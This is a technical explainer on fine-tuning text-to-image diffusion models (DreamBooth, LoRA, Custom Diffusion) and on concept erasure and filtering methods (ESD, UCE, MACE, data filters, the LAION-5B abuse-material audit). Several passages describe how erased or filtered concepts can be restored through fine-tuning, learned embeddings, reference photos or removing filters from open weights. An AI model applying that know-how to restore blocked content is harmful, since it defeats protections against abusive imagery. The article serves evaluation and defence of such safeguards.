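L = error on the user's photographs, captioned "a [V] dog" + λ × error on the generated pictures, captioned "a dog"

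The second term is the prior-preservation loss, and λ sets how much it counts. Suppose λ is 1, and a change to the model's weights would lower the error on the user's dog from 0.10 to 0.06 but raise the error on ordinary dogs from 0.05 to 0.12. Without the second term, training would favour this change. With it, the total loss would rise from 0.15 to 0.18, so training favours a different change that doesn't raise the error on ordinary dogs.

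In a test on 15 subjects with Imagen, the extra term reduced the similarity between ordinary members of the class and the user's subject from 0.664 to 0.493. Pictures of the subject became slightly more varied, but their likeness to it fell a little, from 0.712 to 0.684. The term protects only the subject's class, so training on a dog this way does not protect the model's concepts of parachutes or bicycles.

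The number of photographs needed depends on how common the subject is. For a corgi, a single photograph gave a likeness score of 0.798, and four raised it to 0.876. For an unusual backpack, the score rose from 0.494 with one photograph to 0.604 with four. A fifth photograph did not help in either case, though the experiment covered only these two subjects.

DreamBooth produces a complete new set of denoiser weights. At four bytes each, the 860 million weights take up 3.4 gigabytes, so a user who trains on ten subjects separately needs ten files of that size.

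### Custom Diffusion

Kumari, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Concept Customization of Text-to-Image Diffusion*, asked whether training had to change so much. They fine-tuned the whole denoiser on pictures of moongates, circular gateways in Chinese gardens, and measured how much each weight changed relative to its starting value. The cross-attention layers changed most, although they contain only 5% of the weights.

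Custom Diffusion therefore trains only W_K and W_V, the matrices in these layers that receive the text, and the embedding of a new word, V\*, which stands for a personal subject, as in "a V\* dog". Training used as few as four pictures of a subject and took about six minutes on two A100 processors. The file for each concept is 75 megabytes, compared with about 3 gigabytes for DreamBooth.

The loss is again the noise-prediction error. Without further precautions, a model trained on moongates also drew moongate-like shapes for "a photo of a moon". Kumari and colleagues largely solved this problem by adding real photographs whose captions resembled the new one. They also tried adding pictures that the model had generated, as in DreamBooth. The kernel inception distance (KID) between generated and real pictures of similar subjects, where lower is better, was 0.0210 when they added real photographs,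 0.0347 when they added generated pictures and 0.0326 when they added neither. Generated pictures therefore didn't prevent the damage in this test, although a similar precaution had worked for Ruiz and colleagues. The two groups trained different parts of different models and measured the damage differently, so their results don't strictly contradict each other.

Because each concept changes only W_K and W_V, a user can also merge concepts after training them separately. For each of these matrices, the program looks for a new matrix W that changes the response to ordinary captions as little as possible:

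minimise ‖W·C_reg − W₀·C_reg‖, subject to W·c₁ = W₁·c₁ and W·c₂ = W₂·c₂

W₀ is the original matrix, and C_reg contains the encoded text of about 1,000 random captions. W₁ and W₂ are the matrices trained for the two concepts, and c₁ and c₂ are the encoded words for them. The conditions force the merged matrix to produce exactly the same output for each new word as the matrix trained for that concept. The problem can be solved directly in about two seconds. Some pairs still failed, such as a pet cat with a pet dog, which the original model also had trouble drawing together.

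### LoRA

LoRA originated in research on language models. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, wanted to avoid storing a full copy of GPT-3, with its 175 billion weights, for every task. They suspected that the changes made by fine-tuning follow a simple pattern, so that a few numbers would be enough to describe them. Their method keeps the original matrix W₀ fixed and learns a change to it as the product of two thin matrices:

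W = W₀ + B·A

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r, called the rank, limits how complicated the change can be.

Suppose W₀ has three rows and three columns, and the rank is 1. Let B be the column (1, 2, 0) and A the row (0.1, 0, 0.3). Then B·A adds 0.1, 0 and 0.3 to the first row of W₀, twice these amounts to the second, and nothing to the third. The six numbers in B and A determine all nine changes, but every row of the change must be a multiple of A. With a rank of 2, each row could be a combination of two different rows.

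With larger matrices, the saving is much greater. One of the key matrices in Stable Diffusion 1.4 turns the 768 numbers for each token into a key of 320 numbers. The full matrix has

320 × 768 = 245,760 weights.

A LoRA of rank 4 trains

4 × (320 + 768) = 4,352 numbers,

or 1.8% as many. The number grows in proportion to the rank. At rank 320 the add-on could represent any change to this matrix, but it would have 348,160 numbers, more than the matrix itself.

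B is all zeros when training starts, so the model initially behaves exactly as before. After training, a program can add B·A to the weights once, so generating a picture takes no longer than with the original model. The program can later subtract B·A or replace it with another add-on. For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues reduced the file for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The file is useful only together with the W₀ it was trained with.

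LoRA restricts how the weights can change, but it doesn't specify the pictures, captions or loss used in training. Users can train an image model with LoRA, the noise-prediction loss and DreamBooth's captions, a combination that *Orthogonal Adaptation for Modular Customization of Diffusion Models* (2023) calls DB-LoRA. The number of pictures depends on the subject and the training procedure.

| Method | What the training changes | What stays fixed | Pictures of the subject | Size of the result for Stable Diffusion 1 |
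|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textual inversion | One text embedding | All weights | 3–5 | 768 numbers, about 3 kilobytes |
| DreamBooth | The whole denoiser, in some versions also the text encoder | The autoencoder | 3–5 | About 3 gigabytes |
| Custom Diffusion | W_K, W_V and one text embedding | All other weights | 4 or more | 75 megabytes |
| LoRA | Two thin matrices for each chosen weight matrix | All original weights | No set number | At rank 4, 4,352 numbers for a 320 × 768 matrix |

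LoRA has also been easier to use with newer designs. Custom Diffusion relies on separate cross-attention layers, which transformers like the one in Stable Diffusion 3 lack. Hu and colleagues designed LoRA for transformers and note that it can in principle be applied to any layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix. For example, artists have used it with FLUX.1 [dev], an earlier open-weight transformer from Black Forest Labs.

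### Steering a model and changing it

Textual inversion gives the model a new input, while the other three methods change the calculation that turns the input into a picture. A learned embedding can therefore only steer the model towards something it can already generate with its fixed weights, whereas fine-tuning can change what the model can generate.

A miniature W_V matrix illustrates the difference. Suppose it takes a text embedding of two numbers, c₁ and c₂, and computes

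first value = c₁ + 2c₂

second value = 0·c₁ + 0·c₂

If the rest of the network draws a canopy only when the values are 5 and 5, no embedding will produce one, because the second value is always 0. Someone has to change the zero weights. Now suppose the second line is 3c₁ + c₂ instead. The embedding (1, 2) then gives 5 and 5. There may be no word with that embedding, in which case no typed prompt produces a canopy, but textual inversion could still find it.

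A model can therefore draw more than it draws in response to words. Consistent with this, Gal and colleagues found that a single learned embedding reproduced details of mugs and teapots that 30-word descriptions had failed to convey. A provider who tests an edited model only with typed prompts may overlook concepts that the model can still draw, and researchers have recovered erased concepts with learned embeddings.

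The limit of steering is harder to see in real models. Ruiz and colleagues argue that the frozen model's limited expressiveness restricts what textual inversion can do. They compared it with DreamBooth on 30 subjects, using Stable Diffusion for both. DreamBooth scored 0.668 on DINO likeness, against 0.569 for textual inversion and 0.774 for real photographs of the same subject. When people compared pairs of pictures, they chose DreamBooth for likeness in 68% of cases and textual inversion in 22%. For matching the prompt, they chose DreamBooth in 81% and textual inversion in 12%.

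Kumari and colleagues found the opposite order for likeness. In their test on ten subjects and scenes, images made with textual inversion had a CLIP similarity to the training pictures of 0.827, and those made with DreamBooth 0.776. The choice of measure doesn't fully explain the disagreement, because Ruiz and colleagues also measured CLIP similarity and DreamBooth scored higher, at 0.803 against 0.780. The two tests also used different subjects, prompts and implementations of DreamBooth.

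Both groups found that textual inversion followed prompts less well. Kumari and colleagues suspect that it overfits, producing images close to the training photographs whatever else the prompt asks for. This would raise its similarity score. If they are right, the frozen weights could produce the subject well enough, and the difficulty was placing it in new scenes. A poor result doesn't prove that no suitable embedding exists, because training may have failed to find it.

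Fine-tuning can also resemble learning a new embedding. Custom Diffusion changes only the weights that process the text. The key matrix in the size example has 768 inputs and only 320 outputs, so many different text embeddings lead to the same key. The original matrix could produce almost any key that the trained matrix produces if it were given a different embedding. In such a layer, changing the matrix therefore has much the same effect on a given word as changing its embedding. This argument doesn't hold for every layer, because some have keys with more than 768 numbers. Custom Diffusion can also adjust each layer separately, and keys separately from values, whereas textual inversion uses the same 768 numbers for all of them.

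The original Stable Diffusion was bad at drawing moongates, which are round openings in walls. Training only W_K, W_V and, where needed, a new word corrected this. The layers that turn keys and values into shapes did not change, so they must already have been able to draw such an opening. When Kumari and colleagues trained the whole denoiser instead, the average likeness across their ten test subjects was slightly lower, at 0.748 compared with 0.775.

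Even full fine-tuning on a few pictures depends heavily on what the model learned before. After DreamBooth training on four frontal photographs of a cat, a model could show the cat from behind, a view that must have come from its earlier training on other cats. Where the earlier training offers less, the results are weaker. *Learning from Small Data*, a study of seventeenth-century painting, found that LoRA transferred palette, texture and brushwork, but none of the trained models reproduced the coherent composition and symbolism of the historical works.

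Methods for teaching a concept either change the model's weights or leave them unchanged, but this difference doesn't determine how much new ability the model gains. Successful fine-tuning may teach the model to draw a new shape, or it may only connect a word to a shape the model could already draw. The second possibility would explain why a model needs so little training to draw parachutes again after that concept has been erased.

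### Why the loss can't tell whose pictures they are

People usually need personalisation for subjects that the provider could not have included. Gal and colleagues mention a childhood toy and new product designs, and Ruiz and colleagues made a comic strip whose main character looks the same in every frame. In *Text2Autochrome*, Kühn, Sinha and colleagues (2025) trained a LoRA on a digitised collection of autochromes, an early form of colour photograph, so that a prompt could produce new pictures with that look. Users can add a subject without asking the provider, and those who train on their own computers don't have to send private photographs to a company.

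Personalisation can also reduce a model's bias. Gal and colleagues used Stable Diffusion's predecessor, whose pictures of doctors showed little variety in gender and ethnicity. They trained a replacement for the word "doctor" on a small, more diverse set of pictures, and the doctors generated with it were more varied.

The same training can also add subjects that the provider or somebody else wants to keep out. Kumari and colleagues taught their model two artists' styles from 13 and 15 pictures, and thanked the artists for sharing their work. If a stranger copied the same pictures from a website and trained with the same captions, settings and random numbers, the resulting file would be identical. The artists' consent changes neither the pixels nor the noise that the denoiser has to predict.

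Aperture's *How Can Image-Makers Open Up AI’s Mysterious “Black Box”?* describes a project that trained LoRAs to simulate photographs in the styles of Dorothea Lange and Gordon Parks, because prompts alone had not given the desired look. Even people who know where the pictures came from may disagree about whether this is a study of photographic history or imitation, but the training loss is the same in either case.

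Gal and colleagues warned in 2022 that users might train on an artist's pictures without consent instead of paying for the work. At the time, they thought their method preserved identity too poorly for convincing images of private individuals to be a concern. Personalisation as a whole now does raise that concern, since Wagner and Cetinić (2026), in *Perpetuating misogyny with generative AI*, found many shared models intended to mimic real people.

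A provider can screen the training pictures if the fine-tuning runs on its own machines, but it can't screen them through the formula. With an open-weight model, the person who does the training also chooses the formula. DreamBooth's second term protects the model's ability to draw ordinary dogs only because the user wants to keep that ability. A term that protected an erasure would likewise work only as long as the user left it in.

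### Reference pictures instead of training

A user can also supply a subject without training anything if the model accepts a picture as input, as DALL-E 2 did in 2022. In the comparison by Gal and colleagues, DALL-E 2's variations on a picture were sometimes more attractive than those from textual inversion, especially for well-known objects such as Aladdin's lamp. It reproduced the details of personal objects less well, since these were unlikely to be in its image encoder's training data.

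Later methods use better encoders. According to the survey *Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2024), FastComposer uses an image encoder to put several subjects in one picture without fine-tuning. However, *MC²* (2024) explains that encoder-based methods usually fine-tune the model beforehand to accept identity information from reference pictures. After the developer does this once, users can supply new subjects without training the model for each one.

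*DreamTuner* (2023) needs only one reference picture, which a subject encoder passes to the denoiser, though a little fine-tuning on the subject still improved the likeness. *IC-Custom* (2025) treats customisation as learning from context. FLUX.2 accepts reference pictures along with the prompt.

A reference picture, like textual inversion, steers the model without changing its weights, but it can carry much more information. The latent of a 512 × 512 photograph has about 21 times as many numbers as a learned word for Stable Diffusion 1.4. *Equilibrated Diffusion* (2026) reports that, because text embeddings describe spatial structure poorly, several methods feed the subject into the self-attention layers, through which the parts of a picture influence one another. With the extra detail, however, these methods tend to copy the reference subject so completely that the picture no longer follows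 the prompt.

Reference pictures and better prompt-following have made some fine-tuning unnecessary. A 2026 conference talk published by Web Directions argues that LoRA made sense when image models were harder to control, but that a precise prompt can now often achieve the same result. This is practical advice, not a measured result, and the talk acknowledges that fine-tuning is sometimes still necessary. A prompt can't describe a particular dog any better than it could in 2022, so a reference picture is the realistic alternative to training for personal subjects.

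The provider of a hosted model can refuse reference pictures as well as prompts, but the provider of an open-weight model sees neither. If an open-weight model accepts reference pictures, users can ask for a parachute with a photograph instead of naming it. A test of whether parachutes have been erased therefore has to include photographs of parachutes, with prompts that never mention the word, as well as the prompt "a parachute".

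## How do providers try to keep a concept out?

A provider that doesn't want its model to draw parachutes can take them out of the training data, edit the weights after training, or check prompts and pictures while people use the model. Filtering the data happens first, and mistakes in it are the most expensive to correct because the provider has to train the model again.

### Filtering the training data

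In the best-known early attempt, Stability AI removed explicit images from the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Gandikota and colleagues compared this model with Stable Diffusion 1.4 on I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that often lead models to produce inappropriate pictures, although many contain no explicit terms. A nudity detector flagged 796 pictures from version 1.4 and 417 from version 2.0, just over half as many.

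Version 2.1, which had a milder filter, also improved only modestly on version 1.4. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) counted exposed body parts instead of pictures and found 743 for version 1.4 and 586 for version 2.1. More than half of these were armpits, bellies and feet, which a provider may not mind. Without them, the count still fell only from 362 to 262.

Users complained that the filtering had made ordinary pictures worse. The scores that Lu, Wang and colleagues report on everyday captions barely show this. Version 2.1 had a slightly worse FID than version 1.4 (14.9 compared with 14.0) and a slightly better CLIP similarity. Few people can afford to repeat 150,000 hours of computing with a different filter, and Gandikota and colleagues point out that the cost of training makes it hard to tell which change in the data had which effect.

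A filter is a classifier, and its mistakes add up in a very large dataset. If 1% of 5 billion pictures are explicit and the filter finds 99% of those, 500,000 explicit pictures remain. A stricter filter would leave fewer, but it would discard more harmless pictures. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) argues that simple filtering often requires providers to discard so much data that general image quality suffers, and that it can introduce new biases.

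### The audit of LAION-5B

A 2023 audit showed how much a filter can miss. Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on pictures from LAION-5B, an index of 5.85 billion links to captioned pictures on the public web. The non-profit LAION says it filtered its datasets for illegal content before releasing them. But in December 2023, David Thiel, chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported finding more than 3,200 images of suspected child sexual abuse in the index, in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023).

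Outside organisations had confirmed about 1,000 of the suspected images, according to an Associated Press story carried by TRT World. The suspected images made up roughly one entry in 1.8 million, but the Stanford group still thought they probably influenced what the models could produce.

LAION withdrew its datasets just before the report was published. On 30 August 2024, LAION (2024) released a revised version, Re-LAION-5B, prepared with the Stanford Internet Observatory and two organisations that combat child abuse online, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. The revision removed 2,236 links that matched lists of suspected material, according to The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images*. Such lists contain only what somebody has already found, so LAION claims only to have removed *known* links.

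Cleaning the index did not change the models that developers had already trained on it. The Stanford report recommended withdrawing those models "where feasible". PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) reports that Runway, which had worked with Stability AI, later removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. The removal did not affect existing copies. Stability AI told the Associated Press that it hosted only filtered versions of Stable Diffusion.

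### Permitted parts, forbidden whole

Even a filter that makes no mistakes can fail to keep a concept out, because a model can combine things that never appeared together in its training data. Suppose a provider removes every picture of a purple church from the data. The model still learns what churches look like from grey ones, and what purple looks like from flowers and curtains. When somebody types "a purple church", both words influence the denoiser through cross-attention, and the model produces a purple church.

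Researchers call this ability composition. Users value it because it lets them ask for pictures that nobody has taken. According to the Associated Press story, anti-abuse researchers thought before the LAION audit that models produced abusive imagery of children only through composition, by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from innocent photographs of children. The audit pointed to a second source, abuse images in the training data, but removing those images leaves composition intact.

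To prevent the combination, a provider has to remove at least one of the concepts being combined. Gandikota and colleagues mention that GLIDE's developers removed all pictures of people from a training set. This is a drastic measure, since users expect such a model to draw people. Black Forest Labs filters out several categories of nude and pornographic images, as well as known abuse material. The company's *Capable, Open, and Safe* (2026) gives two reasons for limiting the model's exposure to such material: users might draw on harmful features in the data, or combine lawful features into an unlawful picture. But *eval-unlearn* (2026), a proposal for comparing removal methods, describes retraining on selected data as often ineffective because models can combine the concepts that remain.

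The most direct test of filtering, *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025), concludes that it gives "limited protection to closed-weight models and no protection to open-weight models". People with few resources could obtain the filtered concepts through fine-tuning even when the filter made no mistakes.

Filtering could still be worthwhile if it made a concept harder to add later. It might, because a model trained without pictures of canopies has to learn their shape, whereas an edited model may only have to reconnect the word "parachute" to a shape it can already draw. To measure the difference, researchers would train two models on data that differed only in whether it included parachutes, erase parachutes from the model trained on them, and then fine-tune both on the same pictures. Nobody seems to have published a good test of this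 kind. The 2025 study shows that fine-tuning can add a filtered concept to a model, but not how much harder filtering makes this.

### ESD: training away from the concept

Concept erasure modifies a finished model, so a provider can use it when they discover a problem only after training. ESD erases a concept by reversing classifier-free guidance.

Gandikota and colleagues begin with a formula for the pictures that the edited model should produce:

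P_new(x) ∝ P_old(x) / P_old(c | x)^η

P_old(x) is the probability that the original model produces picture x, P_old(c | x) is the probability that x shows the concept c, and η sets the strength of the erasure. For example, suppose c is "parachute" and the model can produce only two pictures, each with a probability of 0.5. The first picture has a 0.8 probability of showing a parachute, and the second has a 0.1 probability. With η = 1, the formula gives 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 for the first and 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 for the second. Dividing each result by their sum gives the new probabilities, 11% for the first picture and 89% for the second. With η = 3, the first picture's probability falls to 0.2%.

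Nobody can calculate these probabilities for real pictures, but a denoiser only needs to know in which direction they increase. Bayes' rule replaces P_old(c | x) with P_old(x | c) · P(c) / P_old(x). Taking logarithms and then gradients removes P(c), which is the same for every picture:

∇ log P_new(x) = ∇ log P_old(x) − η · (∇ log P_old(x | c) − ∇ log P_old(x))

At a given noise level, the predicted noise is proportional to such a gradient, with the opposite sign. The same formula therefore holds for the predictions and gives a target for training:

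target = ε_old(z_t, t) − η · (ε_old(z_t, t, c) − ε_old(z_t, t))

Suppose that for one number in the latent, the original denoiser predicts a noise of 0.2 without a prompt and 0.5 for "parachute". With η = 1, the target is

0.2 − 1 × (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.1.

Training uses two copies of the denoiser, one frozen and one that changes. At each step, the changing copy partly denoises a latent for the prompt "parachute". The program then runs the frozen copy on this latent twice, with and without the prompt, to calculate the target. It adjusts the changing copy to bring its prediction for "parachute" closer to the target. Gandikota and colleagues repeat this 1,000 times.

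Guidance then amplifies the edit when somebody uses the model. With the original weights and a guidance weight of 7.5, the predictions 0.2 and 0.5 resulted in 2.45. If training reaches its target and the prediction without a prompt stays at 0.2, the result becomes

0.2 + 7.5 × (−0.1 − 0.2) = −2.05,

so the word "parachute" now steers the picture away from parachutes.

ESD has two main variants: ESD-x, which changes only the denoiser's cross-attention layers, and ESD-u, which changes its other layers. Gandikota and colleagues examined similar pictures of cars made from different prompts and found that cross-attention contributed to the car when the prompt contained the word "car", while self-attention contributed either way. They therefore recommend ESD-x for an artist's style, which people usually request by name, and ESD-u for objects and nudity, which can appear even when the prompt doesn't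 mention them. Removing Van Gogh's style with ESD-u also removed some features of other painters' styles.

On the I2P prompts, ESD-u reduced the number of flagged pictures from 796 to 134, while the filtered Stable Diffusion 2.0 produced 417. Raising the erasure strength, η, removes slightly more nudity but does much more damage to pictures of ordinary objects. With η = 1, the method removed 83% of nudity and lowered a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects by 7%. With η = 3, the figures were 88% and 14%, and with η = 10 they were 92% and 34%.

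### UCE: calculating new weights directly

A provider usually wants to remove more than one concept, and repeated fine-tuning can gradually damage a model. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) presents UCE, a method that needs no training. UCE changes only the matrices W_K and W_V in the cross-attention layers. Both act on their input only by matrix multiplication, so a formula gives the best new matrix.

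The provider makes two lists. List E contains the text embeddings of concepts to erase, each with a replacement, such as "art" for a particular painter. List P contains concepts to preserve. The new matrix W should minimise

sum over E of ‖W·c_i − v_i‖² + sum over P of ‖W·c_j − W_old·c_j‖²

Here v_i is the output of the old matrix for the replacement. The first sum makes the model respond to an erased name as it used to respond to the replacement, and the second keeps its responses to preserved concepts the same. Setting the derivative to zero gives the solution:

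W = (Σ_E v_i·c_iᵀ + Σ_P W_old·c_j·c_jᵀ) · (Σ_E c_i·c_iᵀ + Σ_P c_j·c_jᵀ)⁻¹

A small example uses embeddings of two numbers and a matrix with a single row, W_old = (5, 1). Let "parachute" be (1, 0) and "sky" be (0, 1). The old matrix gives 5 for "parachute" and 1 for "sky". If the provider replaces "parachute" with "sky" and preserves "sky", the formula gives W = (1, 1). Both words now give 1, so the edit works exactly as intended for the two words on the lists.

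The word "kite", with the embedding (0.5, 1), is on neither list. Its output falls from 3.5 to 1.5 because part of its embedding points in the same direction as "parachute". The provider can add "kite" to the preservation list, but then two weights have to meet three conditions, so the formula gives a compromise of about (1.44, 1.89). The output for "kite" recovers only to 2.61, while "parachute" rises to 1.44 and "sky" to 1.89, although both should be 1. Real embeddings have 768 numbers, which leaves room to meet many more conditions, but the same conflict arises.

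The calculation takes less than a minute. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues tested UCE on the ten Imagenette objects without a preservation list. After UCE erased the parachute, a classifier found it in 1.4% of pictures, compared with 23.8% after ESD-u. The average accuracy for the ten erased objects fell from 78.2% to 2.6%, while accuracy on the other objects was 79.8%, slightly higher than before the edit. UCE did worst on the garbage truck, which the classifier still found in 14.8% of pictures. When the group erased all ten objects from one model, the average accuracy was 4.0%.

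To find the limit, they erased growing numbers of artists from a list of 1,000 and preserved the rest. They then scored the model on ordinary captions.

| Artists erased | CLIP similarity | FID |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 14.5 |
| 10 | 31.5 | 15.6 |
| 100 | 30.1 | 15.1 |
| 500 | 21.1 | 72.4 |
| 1,000 | 16.8 | 85.5 |

The model remained usable with 100 artists erased but not with 500. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues suggest that it needs a critical mass of artists to produce good pictures.

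The preservation list may matter as much as the number of erased names. When Lu, Wang and colleagues used UCE to erase 100 artists, the FID rose to 77.7, compared with 15.1 in the original test, which preserved 900 artists. UCE also damaged the model in their celebrity experiment, which preserved only 100 people.

### MACE: erasing a hundred concepts

Lu, Wang and colleagues developed MACE after noticing that information about a concept can remain in the words around its name, even when the name itself is removed. In "a parachute over a field", for example, the text encoder also puts some information about the parachute into the embedding of "field". When the group replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the end-of-prompt marker, the model still drew a puppy.

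MACE first edits W_K and W_V with a formula much like UCE's, but applies it to the words around the concept's name. In "a parachute over a field", it changes the keys and values of "field" to those "field" would have in, say, "a sky over a field". It leaves the keys and values of "parachute" unchanged.

The second step deals with the name by training a separate LoRA for each concept. The original model generates eight pictures of the concept, and a segmentation program marks where in each picture it appears. Training then reduces the attention that these areas pay to the concept's name:

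loss = sum over tokens and layers of ‖A ⊙ M‖²

A contains the attention weights for one token at every position in the picture. M is 1 where the concept appears and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ multiplies the two position by position. If "parachute" has an attention weight of 0.88 at a position on the canopy, that position adds 0.77 to the loss. Once training lowers the weight to 0.1, the position adds only 0.01. Attention weights sum to 1, so other words gain the influence that "parachute" loses.

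The training concentrates on noise levels between about 200 and 400 out of 1,000. At higher levels, a portrait is a vague outline that could become almost anyone. Changing the model's predictions there to remove Bill Clinton would also affect images of Bill Murray, who has the same first name.

The last step uses another formula to combine the LoRAs into a single matrix. This matrix matches each LoRA's output for the name it erases as closely as possible, while preserving the output for general captions.

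Lu, Wang and colleagues compared the methods by erasing ten everyday objects and animals, such as an aeroplane and a cat, each from a fresh copy of Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used CLIP to classify the pictures and also tried three synonyms for each name. The average accuracies, in per cent, were:

| Method | Erased concept | Its synonyms | Other nine concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 98.6 | 83.6 | 98.6 |
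| ESD-x | 26.9 | 31.6 | 97.3 |
| ESD-u | 18.3 | 16.3 | 86.8 |
| UCE | 13.5 | 23.2 | 98.5 |
| MACE | 8.5 | 10.5 | 97.4 |

UCE damaged other concepts least but left more of the erased concept in place, especially when the prompt used a synonym. Its results also varied widely by concept, with the classifier still detecting an aeroplane in 40.3% of pictures but a car in only 4.7%. ESD-u handled synonyms better than ESD-x and UCE but damaged other concepts most. MACE had the lowest accuracy on erased concepts and their synonyms, though this comparison comes from its own developers.

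MACE was designed to erase longer lists of concepts. After it erased 100 celebrities, a face-recognition program identified them in 4.3% of pictures, down from 96.5%. For 100 celebrities who weren't erased, the figure fell from 93.9% to 84.6%. When its developers trained the LoRAs on all noise levels equally, the program identified the other celebrities in only 61.8% of pictures and still recognised the erased ones in 18.7%. In the same test, when asked for an erased celebrity, the ESD variants often produced a picture without a face rather than a picture of somebody else.

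Erasing 100 artists' styles with ESD-u reduced the CLIP similarity for artists who were meant to be kept from 28.9 to 19.6, roughly the score of a picture with no trace of the requested subject. MACE kept it at 28.6. But MACE's combined score for erasure and preservation also fell as the number of erased concepts rose from 10 to 100, and Lu, Wang and colleagues warn that this could become a problem when erasing thousands.

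### Which other concepts suffer

Most of these tests measure damage on objects barely related to the erased one. An edit could leave pictures of French horns and churches intact and still ruin those of hot-air balloons. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, tested this with 25 concepts in five groups, such as dogs, vehicles and musical instruments. They erased concepts one at a time and generated 500 pictures of every concept after each edit.

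Erasing a concept mostly damaged similar concepts. Erasing the English springer, a breed of spaniel, also made the model worse at drawing other spaniels and setters, but hardly affected most vehicles and buildings. The model also got worse at drawing oboes and bell cotes, the small structures that hold church bells, no matter which concept was erased. The original model already drew both poorly, with a detection rate of around 60%, compared with nearly 100% for most other concepts. Concepts that a model has barely learned may therefore be the first to disappear. The pattern was much the same in Stable Diffusion 2.1.

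Bui and colleagues also tested different replacements for the unwanted concept. A synonym did little damage to other concepts but barely erased the unwanted one. An empty prompt or an unrelated object erased it but did more damage to related concepts. A closely related concept worked best, such as a Clumber spaniel for an English springer or a moving van for a garbage truck, because the model then has to change less. Their method searches for such a replacement automatically.

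A low target accuracy can also depend on which pictures the testers generated. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* reports that erased concepts often reappeared when only the starting noise changed. In a test of standard methods, nearly 1,000 of 4,000 pictures still contained the concept. A provider therefore has to test many samples of starting noise as well as many prompts.

### Newer models and newer methods

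ESD, UCE and MACE date from when Stable Diffusion 1.4 was the usual test model. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) explains that UCE works with any model whose cross-attention processes the text with plain matrix multiplications. MACE also depends on the noise levels of a diffusion model, so it doesn't work on autoregressive models. Neither method applies directly to transformers without separate cross-attention layers, such as the one in Stable Diffusion 3.

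Some methods from 2026 use a different training objective as well as changing different layers. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) erases concepts from flow-matching models by optimising a reward, whereas ESD gives the denoiser a fixed target for each prediction.

In *Beyond Text Prompts*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) train a model to erase a concept using pictures as well as text, because a few words rarely cover everything the concept can look like. To erase churches, for example, their method blends the embeddings of phrases such as "gothic church" and "church tower" in random proportions and uses generated pictures of churches as a visual guide. Li and colleagues acknowledge that earlier methods using pictures tended to erase too much, since it is hard for a model to separate the concept's features from the rest of a reference picture. They therefore test whether a model trained to erase guns can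 still draw things with a similar shape or setting.

Shi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *OrthoEraser*, leave the weights alone and intervene while the model is generating a picture. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that splits the model's internal numbers, called activations, into many features, most of which are inactive at any one time. They identify the features linked to an unwanted concept, then the harmless ones that change when the program removes it. From these they calculate a direction d to remove and a matrix P that picks out the part of d shared with the harmless features. The program corrects the activations h as follows:

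d* = (I − P)·d

h_new = h − λ·d*

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and λ sets the strength. If d is (3, 4) and the harmless features lie along the first coordinate, then d* is (0, 4). With λ = 1, activations of (5, 6) become (5, 2), so the harmless part stays at 5.

On the I2P prompts, OrthoEraser reduced the number of detected body parts from 646 to 5, compared with 121 for ESD, and hardly changed the CLIP similarity for ordinary captions. But the concept stays out only while the additional program runs, so in this respect OrthoEraser is more like a filter than like ESD.

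### Filters and steering during use

Before such methods existed, users could steer a model during generation with a simpler tool, the negative prompt. The program replaces the empty prompt in the guidance formula with the unwanted concept, so guidance pushes the picture away from it. Safe Latent Diffusion also changes the guidance, by adding a safety term. In a user study by Gandikota and colleagues, both methods removed artists' styles less thoroughly than ESD. Ratings of the imitations averaged 2.22 out of 5 with negative prompts, 2.00 with Safe Latent Diffusion and 1.12 with ESD, where a lower rating means more thorough removal.

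Filters check the prompt or the finished picture without changing how the model draws. A prompt filter can refuse a request before the model runs, but it can't catch everything, since many of the I2P prompts that led to explicit pictures contained no explicit terms. *Espresso* (2024) describes the usual output filter, in which a classifier looks for the unwanted concept in the finished picture and the program serves a replacement image if the classifier finds it. The filter supplied with Stable Diffusion returned a black picture.

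A provider can update a filter without changing the model, and the filter still works when an erasure has failed. Suppose 2% of attempts to get a forbidden picture from an edited model succeed, and the output filter misses 5% of those pictures. With the filter in place, only 0.1% of attempts succeed, but the rate is still 2% for anyone who runs the weights without it.

Black Forest Labs combines all these measures. According to the company's account of 24 February 2026, it filtered the training data for FLUX.2, then fine-tuned the models in several rounds to suppress certain concepts in pictures made from text and in edits of uploaded pictures. It supplies filters with its open-weight models, and its hosted service checks for sexual content, hate, violence and self-harm.

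Black Forest Labs hired Cinder, an outside firm, to test five open-weight FLUX.2 models before their release. The test used about 3,800 prompts designed to produce sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent. Some were direct requests, some were disguised, and some combined permitted features that could together form a forbidden picture. People then classified the results. Black Forest Labs reports that its models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other popular open-weight models, including some from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Fine-tuning had reduced vulnerabilities by 77 to 98% compared with checkpoints saved earlier in development.

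These are the company's own figures, and they are relative. If an earlier checkpoint had failed on half of the prompts, a 98% reduction would leave failures on 1% of prompts, and a 77% reduction would leave them on 11.5%. The account gives failure rates only relative to that of the most vulnerable model, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0, so readers can't tell how often FLUX.2 failed. Cinder also used only text prompts to test models that can't edit pictures, so not every model faced the same attacks. Black Forest Labs gives no figure for its claim that ordinary moderation could almost eliminate the remaining vulnerabilities.

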